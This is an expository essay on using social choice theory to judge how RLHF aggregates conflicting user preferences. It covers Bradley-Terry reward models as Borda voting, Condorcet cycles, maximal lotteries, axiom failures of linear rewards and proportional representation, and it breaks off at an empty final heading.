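# Fairness criteria from social choice theory for a single AI policy trained on conflicting user preferences

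## What does it mean to train one policy for users who disagree?

Companies that build conversational AI usually train one model and serve it to everybody. As part of that training, people read several answers to the same request and mark the ones they find better, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like those. These raters want different things, and so do the model's users. For example, when parents ask whether a teenager should have a social media account, some want a firm recommendation and others want only the considerations. Training still produces a single model with a single pattern of behaviour, so it settles such disagreements whether or not anyone chose how.

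Social choice theory studies how individual preferences combine into a collective decision, usually in elections and committees. It provides precise criteria for judging whether a decision treats people with conflicting preferences fairly. Applying these criteria to an AI system requires a few definitions. A *policy*, such as a trained language model, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. A *preference group* is a set of users with nearly the same preferences over responses, and its *group share* is the fraction of all users who belong to it.

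### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns human judgments into a policy in two steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the procedure in detail for OpenAI's InstructGPT model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into *pairwise comparisons*, statements that one response is better than another. A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

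In the first step the developers fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a single score, to the comparisons. To connect scores with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers y to z is

P(y over z) = exp r(y) / (exp r(y) + exp r(z)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))).

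Under the model, two responses with equal scores each get half of the choices. A response that scores one point higher than the other gets 73 percent, and one that scores two points higher gets 88 percent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable by minimizing the total loss, where each comparison adds log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists this as the most common objective for reward models.

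The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. This makes the scores a poor guide to how satisfied any user would be, though they can still be used to predict choices.

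In the second step the developers train the policy to produce high-scoring responses. They hold it back somewhat, because the reward model is an approximation built from a finite set of judgments, and a policy that strays far enough will hit on responses that score well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model they started with. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions coincide and rises as they come apart. For a given prompt the training objective is

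average score of the policy's responses − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model),

so a large β makes the penalty weak. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, give the exact optimum: each response keeps its starting probability multiplied by exp(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

β strongly affects how often the model gives answers that a minority prefers. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by half a point, which under Bradley-Terry means that 62 percent of people prefer the higher-scored one. At β = 1, that answer gets 62 percent of the probability. At β = 10, it gets more than 99 percent, so the model almost never gives the answer that the other 38 percent prefer.

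### Noise and conflict

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, everyone has the same scores, and people choose differently only by chance. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), this practice assumes that each person has a preference, that the labelling task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when labellers disagree.

Current work often treats disagreement between annotators as error. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates annotators by taking one true reward function and adding random error to every comparison. The error is large enough to make roughly 30 percent of pairs ambiguous, which the paper treats as a realistic level of disagreement. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) classifies both disagreement among annotators and cognitive bias as annotation error.

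Some disagreement between labellers is error. A tired labeller misreads a response and would pick the other one on a second look, and with enough labels such slips average out. But if people give opposite answers because they want opposite things, more labels only measure the split more exactly, and whoever trains the model still has to decide what to do about it. Error and conflict can look the same in the data. As Halpern and colleagues explain, when a comparison comes out fifty-fifty, every user may be indifferent, or half may strongly want one answer and half the other, and one comparison per person isn't enough to tell which.

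It is hard to establish how much of the disagreement in real training data is conflict rather than noise, partly because few datasets record several people's judgments of the same comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had only one labeller judge most InstructGPT comparisons, because of cost. Where they could check, labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. They also split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent on the unseen labellers, compared with 72.4 percent on those in the training groups. The small drop suggests that these labellers mostly had similar preferences, and it is the study's best evidence for treating their disagreements as noise. But it is weak evidence about the public, because the labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI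 had selected them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) uses better data, with two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelling each of 10,461 comparisons. The crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially on individual items but ranked the six models in the same order, so agreement on average can hide disagreement about particular answers. The analysis could not be repeated on HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, because the published version contains only aggregated scores without annotator identities. Those scores don't let later users distinguish annotators' mistakes from real disagreements.

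Not every disagreement is a clash of values. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, noted that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when two outputs were similar. People asked to choose between near-identical texts may have no settled preference. Better measurement is the remedy for unsettled preferences, while fairness criteria for groups are useful when preferences are stable and opposed.

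### Alignment as a collective decision

When users really do disagree, fitting a single reward model combines their opposed preferences into one collective preference, so it works as an aggregation rule, like a method for counting votes. Halpern and colleagues object mainly that the usual pipeline hides this aggregation by fixing trade-offs among competing values inside a statistical procedure, where no one has to defend them. They identify the procedure with a known voting method, the Borda rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the broader claim that loss functions across machine learning act as implicit aggregation rules.

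In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should use social choice theory to deliberately choose the rule for combining conflicting preferences. They expected this to make the system fairer and more widely accepted by the public. They also expected better answers on questions of fact, since a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important.

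In a small election from their paper, three voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Twenty-three voters rank three options, P, Q and R. Four voters hold the order P, Q, R and four the order P, R, Q; nine hold Q, R, P; four hold R, P, Q; and two hold R, Q, P. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, and R wins with 25 points, ahead of Q with 24 and P with 20. A second rule eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. R is eliminated, and P beats Q by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares two options at a time. The majorities form a cycle (P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats P), so the rule discards the narrowest one, P's 12 to 11 over Q, and Q wins.

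Because the winner depends on the voting rule as well as the votes, social choice theorists compare rules using axioms. An *axiom* is a property that a rule should have whatever preferences people hold. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Unanimity requires that the collective ranking place P above Q if everyone prefers P to Q. Dai and Fleisig (2024) stress in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that axioms make it possible to judge rules when there is no correct answer to check against, as is usually the case with contested prompts.

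Axioms can also conflict. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He proved that if a rule accepts every possible set of rankings, always returns a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimity, and orders any two options based only on how individuals order those two, it must make one person a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the condition to give up is generally the one about pairs, so that preferences about other options can affect how two options are ordered.

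The comparison with voting is debatable. In an election, the candidates are fixed and every voter can rank all of them. Dai and Fleisig point out that in RLHF the possible responses are endless, each labeller sees only a handful, and the resulting scoring function has to work for responses nobody has judged. Some axioms matter less in this setting. Dai and Fleisig see little use for a rule against ties, and they consider strategic voting a less pressing concern than in elections. Conitzer and colleagues take manipulation more seriously. If a labeller's honest rating of a response is 3 out of 10 and they expect two colleagues to give it 6, they can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, while the median would stay at 6. Both positions seem sound, and the difference probably depends on how much a labeller can know about the others. Halpern and colleagues add that users interact with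 the final policy, not the reward model, so a well-behaved scoring function does not guarantee a fair policy.

Another option is to train several policies instead of one. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner party that splits up between restaurants because its members cannot agree on one. This is not always workable, since a national government may need one system that affects all its citizens, and separate systems with different goals may conflict.

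### A policy as a lottery over answers

Unlike an election, which normally has to produce one winner, a policy can give different answers to two people who type the same prompt, because a language model draws each response from a probability distribution. For a fixed prompt, the policy is therefore a lottery over answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that this randomness may be an advantage on controversial questions, since any one answer will leave out considerations that matter to some side of the debate.

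When a policy chooses answers by lottery, how well a group fares can be judged before or after the draw. Before the draw, the measure is the group's *expected utility*, which is the sum of each answer's utility to the group multiplied by the answer's probability. After the draw, the measure is the utility of the answer the user receives. Suppose two equally large groups each have a favourite answer that the other group finds useless. A policy that gives each answer half the time treats the groups identically before the draw, yet half of all users in each group receive a useless answer. This may even out for someone who uses the system every day, but not for someone who asks once about an urgent decision. Criteria that compare expected utilities do not account for this, so a developer who cares about the single answer has to impose a further condition.

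### Three groups and four answers

An invented case gives these ideas numbers. A parent writes: "My daughter is 13 and wants her own social media account. Should I let her?" The model could respond in four ways:

- a: No. She should wait until she is older, and these are the risks.
- b: Yes. Let her have it, and respect her privacy.
- c: No recommendation, only a list of questions for the family to settle.
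- d: A three-month trial with a daily time limit, followed by a review.

Group A consists of cautious parents who want plain advice. They most prefer the flat no (a), and would rather get permissive advice (b) than no advice (c). Group B most prefers b, and would rather get no advice than a flat no. Group C dislikes a machine giving verdicts on parenting, so it most prefers c, but it prefers a to b. All three groups rank the compromise, the trial (d), second. Each group's utility is 1 for its first choice, x for d, 0.1 for its third choice and 0 for its last, where x is between 0.1 and 1.

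| Group | Share | Ranking, best first | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Utility of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | a, d, b, c | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | x |
| B | 0.35 | b, d, c, a | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | x |
| C | 0.20 | c, d, a, b | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | x |

The *compromise value* x measures how sharply the groups conflict over outcomes. If x is 0.9, everyone is nearly as happy with the trial as with their favourite answer, so the groups conflict little. If x is 0.15, the trial is barely better than a third choice, and what one group gains another loses. Giving all groups the same x is a simplification, and so is assuming that utilities can be compared across groups at all.

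If every user answers comparisons according to the group's ranking, without slips, adding up the shares gives the majority on each pair.

| Majority preference | Groups on this side | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| d over a | B, C | 0.55 |
| d over b | A, C | 0.65 |
| d over c | A, B | 0.80 |
| a over b | A, C | 0.65 |
| b over c | A, B | 0.80 |
| c over a | B, C | 0.55 |

Answer d is a *Condorcet winner*, meaning that it beats each of the other answers in a pairwise majority vote. It wins although no group ranks it first. Without d, there is no Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it arises even though every individual ranking is consistent.

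A method that gives each answer one score cannot represent a cycle, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cyclic preferences and differences among annotators as two ways people violate the Bradley-Terry assumption, and the example has both. Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce the 0.65 for a over b and the 0.80 for b over c would imply 0.88 for a over c, but the actual figure is 0.45.

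The majority table does not contain x. The groups give the same comparisons whether they would welcome the trial or only tolerate it, so a developer who has only those comparisons cannot tell the two cases apart. Any criterion that depends on x needs another source of information.

This matters even for efficiency, the weakest requirement that social choice theorists place on a decision. The ranking-based form, *Pareto efficiency*, requires that a policy never give an answer if everyone ranks another one higher. All four answers pass, because a, b and c are each some group's favourite and no answer ranks above d for all three groups. The utility-based form, *ex-ante Pareto efficiency*, compares whole policies before the draw. A policy is efficient in this sense if no other policy gives every group at least as much expected utility and some group more.

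The two forms differ on d. A policy that draws a, b and c with probability one third each gives every group an expected value of (1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.37. If x is 0.2, all three groups expect more from this lottery than from a policy that always gives d, so always giving d is inefficient, even though d is the Condorcet winner and passes the ranking-based test. Once x exceeds 0.37, no lottery improves on d for everyone. Whether the inefficiency at low x is a reason to abandon d depends on whether the policy is judged before or after the draw, because each draw gives one group its favourite answer and another its worst, while d gives every group the same value every time.

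A policy can also be efficient in both forms and still be very unfair. Always giving answer a is efficient in both, because any change would lower group A's utility, but it leaves group B with a utility of zero.

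## Which voting rule does ordinary preference training apply?

Efficiency excludes few policies, so what users get depends mostly on the rule that combines their comparisons. Developers who fit a Bradley-Terry reward model implicitly use the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting rule that ranks responses by their *Borda score*. A response's Borda score is the share of the other responses that it beats in a user's ranking, averaged over all users.

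### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose the developers know, for every pair of responses, the exact share of users P(y over z) who prefer y to z. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score at all. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), so that the model predicts a share σ(r(y) − r(z)) for y over z. If training draws pairs of responses at random, it minimizes

L(r) = −average over y and z of [P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))].

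At the best scores, the derivative of L with respect to each r(y) is zero. Working out that derivative gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score (a response drawn against itself counts as a tie). The best fit therefore matches each response's average win rate exactly, even though it may get every individual pair wrong. The left-hand side rises with r(y), because every term in it does. So a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score, which completes the proof.

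Halpern and colleagues trace the result through nearly a century of papers. Ernst Zermelo had the equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but all of them assumed that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2024. The theorem requires a best fit with finite scores. If all users prefer one response to every other, the loss keeps falling as that response's score grows, so no best fit exists unless the developers add a penalty on large scores.

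With only two responses, the Borda rule is the same as majority rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) notes that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on a single pair always gives the higher score to the response with more votes. With three or more responses, the two rules can give different results, because each response has a single score that must fit several comparisons at once.

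### The compromise wins at every x

In the example of the 13-year-old and her social media account, each entry below is the share of users who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| Answer | over a | over b | over c | over d | Total | Total without d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (no) | – | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| b (yes) | 0.35 | – | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| c (questions only) | 0.55 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
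| d (trial) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | – | 2.00 | – |

Dividing the totals by the number of opponents gives the Borda scores and leaves the order unchanged. The trial (d) wins easily, and the fitted reward model scores it about 0.48 above a, 0.53 above b and 1.12 above c. If the starting model gives all four answers equally often, the trained policy gives d 39 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 99 percent of the time at β = 10.

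The comparisons do not contain x, so training selects d even at x = 0.2, where all three groups would expect more from an even lottery over a, b and c. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broad acceptability over deep support. The classic complaint against it is that bland answers beat distinctive ones that some people love and others reject. Whether d is bland or a good compromise depends on x.

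If d is removed, perhaps because the starting model never produces it, b overtakes a by 1.15 to 1.10, although 65 percent of users prefer a to b. Answer b wins because it beats c by a large majority, while a narrowly loses to c. The fitted scores put b about 0.07 above a. They imply that 52 percent of users prefer b to a, when only 35 percent do, and that 63 percent prefer b to c, when 80 percent do. The two errors cancel in b's total. If the starting model gives the remaining answers equal probability, the policy at β = 10 gives b about two thirds of the time and a about one third.

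No user changed their mind about a and b when d disappeared. Arrow's theorem implies that, for some sets of rankings, any reasonable rule must let other options affect how it ranks a pair. This dependence can overturn even an outright majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 Borda points and blue gets 6, so red wins although three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue would have won.

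The outcome also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this for preferences that form a cycle, and the same happens in the example without d. A developer could make any of the three answers win by leaving out one pair, without changing any user's preferences. If labellers compare only a with b and b with c, the fit ranks a first. If they compare only b with c and c with a, it ranks b first, and if they compare only c with a and a with b, it ranks c first.

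Duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the comparison set without d contains the flat no in two wordings that users like equally. Answer a's total rises to 1.60 and b's only to 1.50, so a wins again. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Developers who use it must first decide how to measure closeness.

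With d in the set, adding any number of duplicates no longer changes the winner, provided that labellers compare all pairs equally often, because d does at least as well as every other answer against each opponent. Leaving out pairs can still change the winner. If labellers compare only b with c, c with a, and d with a, the fit ranks b first, although 65 percent of users prefer d to b.

### Majority-voted labels

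Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. The theorem still applies, but every share is now 1 or 0. A response's average win rate becomes the fraction of majority contests it wins, and ranking responses by that fraction is *Copeland's rule*. Unlike the Borda rule, Copeland's rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, because a Condorcet winner wins all its contests.

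In the example, d wins three contests and the others win one each. Without d, each remaining answer wins one contest, so they tie. The fitted scores are then equal, and the trained policy is identical to the starting model. What parents are told is therefore determined by the text the model learned from before any feedback. Majority voting also discards the difference in size between the 80 percent majority for b over c and the 55 percent majority for c over a.

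This helps to explain a more favourable finding about ordinary training. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects the Condorcet winner if only one evaluator labels each comparison. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons met this condition. A single label is also either 1 or 0, so fitting to these labels again amounts to counting contests won.

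But the result counts pairwise wins in the labels, and one evaluator's choice can differ from the majority's. In the example, it often would. If a different randomly chosen user labels each pair, d wins all three of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.80, or about 29 percent. The result is therefore most informative about RLHF on questions where users largely agree. On divisive prompts, developers would have to collect enough labels per pair to find out what the majority wants.

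An and colleagues try to get other voting rules by changing the loss function. For a single comparison, let Δ be the difference between the two scores, and let y be +1 if the user chose the first response and −1 if not. Their "soft Copeland" loss is

−y × tanh(k × (σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2) × Δ²,

where k and τ control how sharply the loss reacts around Δ = 0, and λ keeps the scores finite. The first term levels off, so once a response is clearly ahead, a larger lead earns nothing more. They prove that for any single pair, the best Δ has the sign that the majority wants.

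Their proof that the loss leads to Copeland's rule shows only that a smoothed Copeland score, calculated from the reward model's own comparisons, approaches the ordinary Copeland count of those same comparisons. It does not show that training recovers the Copeland ranking of the users' preferences. When many users label each pair, the pair's influence on the scores is proportional to the size of its majority, but Copeland's rule ignores that size. In the example without d, as λ shrinks, the loss is lowest for the ranking a, b, c, because this ranking overrides only the ten-point majority for c over a. Copeland's rule would declare a tie. The ranking a, b, c contradicts the fewest individual comparisons, which is the aim of Kemeny's rule, another of the rules in the paper.

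### Maximal lotteries

A second family of methods does not use scores. In *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train two policies against each other, with each rewarded for producing the response that more people would choose. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone.

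For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for leaving the starting model, the equilibrium is a *maximal lottery*. Germain Kreweras proposed this rule in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Let M(y, z) be the share of users who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

average of M(y, z) ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and z drawn from q.

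The maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the rule partly for this reason. They report that, in controlled experiments, NLHF followed majorities and handled cycles more reliably than standard RLHF. They also cite a proof that the maximal lottery is the only lottery rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries.

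In the example, the maximal lottery therefore always gives d, as heavily optimized RLHF does. Without d, it gives a with probability 0.6, b with 0.1 and c with 0.3. Compared with a policy that always answers a, this lottery does worse when it draws b, which trails a by 30 points, and better when it draws c, which leads a by 10 points. The two effects cancel, since 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 0. The same calculation gives zero against a policy that always answers b and one that always answers c, so no policy beats the lottery.

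| Group | Share of users | Favourite answer | Probability of favourite | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | a | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.35 | b | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.20 | c | 0.3 | 0.36 |

The maximal lottery gives group B, which has 35 percent of the users, its favourite answer a tenth of the time, and gives the smaller group C its favourite three times as often. In a cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. Answer b gets 0.1 because c beats a by only 10 points, which has little to do with how many people want b. A maximal lottery chooses probabilities so that no majority can object to it on average, rather than giving groups probability in proportion to their size.

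Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, this method gives a single response if there is a Condorcet winner and otherwise spreads probability over at least three. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. In the example, it preserves them only when the compromise is missing, and then very unevenly.

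### Near-ties

When there are only two answers, a maximal lottery gives the minority's answer zero probability. If 51 percent of users prefer the first answer and 49 percent prefer the second, the first is the Condorcet winner and the policy gives it every time. If slightly more than one percent of users switch to the second answer, the policy gives that one every time instead.

Bradley-Terry training reaches the same result gradually as the penalty for leaving the starting model shrinks. A split of 51 to 49 gives a score difference of 0.04. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy gives the larger side's answer a probability of 60 percent at β = 10 and 98 percent at β = 100, approaching 100 percent as the penalty becomes negligible. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization magnifies small errors in the scores. Near a tie, ordinary sampling error can decide which side's answer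 gets nearly all the probability.

A stronger penalty softens the jump, and NLHF as deployed uses one too. But the penalty pulls the policy towards the starting model, which may have favoured either side. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the result lies between a majority winner and a pretrained model that there is no particular reason to think represents anybody. The next section covers a rule that avoids the jump without relying on the starting model, by tying each answer's probability to the size of its support.

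### How often do majorities form cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, a reward model can reproduce every majority preference unless those preferences contain a Condorcet cycle. Cycles are uncommon with three responses. When Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings, about 6 percent were cyclic.

With many responses cycles become almost certain. For n responses and at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses is at least

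1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* attributes the result to a growing pool of annotators, but in the theorems it is the number of responses that grows.

The result depends on assumptions about how labellers form their rankings. In one version, each labeller picks a ranking completely at random, which Liu and colleagues call unrealistic. In the other, every response has a weight, and each labeller builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many responses there are, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labellers.

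Fixed limits are a stronger assumption than they may seem. If no weight is more than ten times any other and there are 1,000 responses, even the best response comes first for only about 1 percent of labellers. Real preferences probably have more structure than that. If users could arrange all the responses on one scale, say from strictest to most permissive, and each user liked responses less the further they were from a favourite point, majorities could not form a cycle (again ignoring ties). A cycle is possible in the example because its groups disagree about both how permissive the advice should be and whether the model should give advice at all. Contested questions often have this form, so cycles are plausible in practice, though the theorems do not establish how common they are.

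Not every cycle matters, either. In the example, answers a, b and c form a cycle, but d beats all three, and both the Borda rule and maximal lotteries choose it. Whether a Condorcet winner exists affects the policy more. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the same two models, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists also falls to zero as the number of responses, n, grows. It falls roughly as 1/√n with three labellers, and almost as fast as 1/n with a large number of labellers. The doubt about fixed limits applies more strongly here, because those limits prevent any response from standing out in a large set.

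### When the reward model cannot score responses freely

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have its own score, independent of the others. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text so that it can score responses nobody has labelled, which means the scores cannot vary independently. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give a simple example in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a score proportional to that feature can rank them in ascending or descending order of the feature, but cannot produce the other four possible rankings.

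A restricted reward model can even overrule a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features. Fitting the weights by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can produce a reward that ranks a response below one that everyone likes less. The fitted reward can also contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

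The construction needs only two features. Responses u, v and w have the feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger of two groups likes both features equally and ranks the responses u, v, w from best to worst. The smaller group wants as little as possible of the first feature, does not care about the second, and ranks them w, v, u. The best Bradley-Terry fit scores v exactly halfway between u and w, which requires putting all the weight on the first feature.

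Suppose each response has a near-copy, and w's copy has slightly less of the first feature than w but gains twice that amount of the second. Both groups prefer the copy to w, but the reward model scores w higher because it uses only the first feature. The unanimous comparison barely affects the fit, since two almost identical responses get almost the same score under any moderate weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to how the training loss treats disagreement. Where groups disagree, the loss heavily penalizes large score differences because each one strongly contradicts somebody. The fitted reward therefore separates responses mainly in comparisons that are frequent or involve very different responses, and it may give no score difference to similar responses even when everyone prefers the same one. More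 flexible models do not automatically solve this, because Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights.

These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur. The reversals in the constructions also involve nearly identical responses, where a mistake does users little harm. Still, unanimity is the weakest requirement for a voting rule, and the unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit meets it.

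Researchers have tried three kinds of repair. In one, Ge and colleagues replaced the loss with a voting procedure that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it picks the response with the best Copeland record among those that a linear reward can place there without violating unanimity. The procedure satisfies unanimity and follows consistent majorities, provided that, for each user, some linear reward could reproduce that user's ranking. They proved that, with linear rewards, no rule that uses only the majority preference on each pair can guarantee unanimity.

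Hollender and Kraiczy kept the same loss but used idealized data, in which the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. With such data, a linear reward satisfies unanimity again, though it can still contradict consistent majorities. Developers could get closer to this by choosing or reweighting comparisons, but they would need more control over the responses than most datasets allow.

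Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as they are. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and consistent majorities. If majorities form a cycle, their method drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never a unanimous one, and still ranks any Condorcet winner first. This works for every set of preferences, but only for responses in the training data, because a new response has no correction. Developers can deploy only the linear part, so they also penalize that part directly for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset that records each annotator's labels, the resulting linear reward violated the axioms 16 percent less often than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

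## Can a policy give each group its share of the answers?

Proportional representation comes from elections that fill many seats, where a party with 35 percent of the vote can take about 35 percent of a parliament. A policy has no seats to divide. If it always gives the same answer to the question about the 13-year-old, users who prefer a different answer get no share of the answers to that question.

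Developers can divide a policy's answers among groups in two ways. They can divide the probability of the answers to a single prompt, so that the favourite answer of 35 percent of users appears 35 percent of the time. Or they can divide the prompts, so that a group with 35 percent of the users gets the answer it prefers on about 35 percent of prompts.

### Sharing out the prompts

*Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) proposes sharing out the prompts. It starts from a model of repeated decisions in which, in each of T rounds, voters mark the alternatives they approve of and a voting rule picks one winner. A voter's utility is the number of rounds in which they approve of the winner. Peters suggests a rule that Edvard Phragmén devised in 1894 for parliamentary elections. The rule tracks how often each voter has approved of the winner so far, and favours alternatives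 popular with voters who have rarely done so.

Phragmén's rule satisfies *proportional justified representation*, which guarantees a group representation based on its size and how often its members agree. If a fraction s of the voters all approve of the same alternative in each of k rounds, then at least s × k rounds (rounded down) must have a winner that some member of the group approves of. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives the example of a quarter of the electorate that agrees in twelve rounds and is therefore owed three. These can be any three rounds, and different members may approve of different winners.

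In RLHF, each prompt is a voting round and the raters are the voters. Suppose 60 percent of raters dislike emojis and 40 percent enjoy them. If developers settle every prompt separately, the majority wins each time and every training label goes to the response without emojis. Under a proportional rule, about 40 percent of the labels would go to responses with emojis. To apply such a rule, developers would have to link each rater's judgments across prompts, which published datasets such as HelpSteer2 do not allow. Peters also notes that raters see only a few prompts each, and that their choices mix taste with judgments of quality. If 40 percent of raters get a sum wrong, their answer should not receive 40 percent of the labels.

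The evidence that proportional rules make a difference is preliminary. Peters reports an experiment with data from the Moral Machine, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The researchers trained a separate preference model for each participant and let these models vote on new cases. Proportional rules produced decisions that reflected several perspectives, while Borda-style rules followed the majority. A single model trained on everyone's pooled answers also gave more majoritarian decisions.

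Even proportional labels may not produce a proportional policy. Peters warns that proportionality could be lost when developers fit the reward model or optimize the policy, and the formulas for ordinary training show how. If nothing in the prompts predicts which 40 percent of the labels favour emojis, the reward model learns only that answers without emojis win 60 percent of the time, which gives a score difference of about 0.4. Optimization multiplies the odds against emojis by exp(β × 0.4), where a large β means a weak KL penalty. At β = 10, a policy that initially used emojis half the time would leave them out 98 percent of the time.

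Preference data usually contain rankings or comparisons, so using approval votes also requires somebody to decide how far down a ranking approval extends. The votes don't show this decision, but it can determine whether the policy gives compromise answers. Suppose 20 prompts split users in the same way as the question about the social media account. If users approve only of their favourite answer, group A is owed that answer on nine prompts, group B on seven and group C on four, which leaves none for the trial (d). If users approve of their top two answers, everybody approves of d, and a policy that always gives d satisfies every user on every prompt.

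Hazon and colleagues therefore ask whether one sequence of decisions can be proportional at every cutoff. In the example, nine rounds of a, seven of b and four of c pass this test even though d never wins, because a round counts for a group if any member approves of the winner. A stricter condition requires a single member of the group to approve of the winner in as many rounds as the group is owed. No sequence in the example can meet it at every cutoff. When users approve only of their favourites, the rounds must split nine, seven and four between a, b and c. When users approve of their top two, they all agree on d, so at least one user must approve of all 20 winners, but under that split no user approves of more than nine. Hazon and colleagues prove that the stricter condition can be impossible to meet with as few as three alternatives.

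If the same cutoff applies to all voters and rounds, some rule can always meet the weaker condition, but only if it sees all the preferences before making its first decision. Developers can do this when they collect their comparisons before training, unlike a system that has to settle prompts as they arrive. If the cutoff can differ by voter and by round, no rule can guarantee the condition. Hazon and colleagues show that serial dictatorship, in which voters take turns choosing the winner, comes as close as any rule can.

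### Random dictatorship

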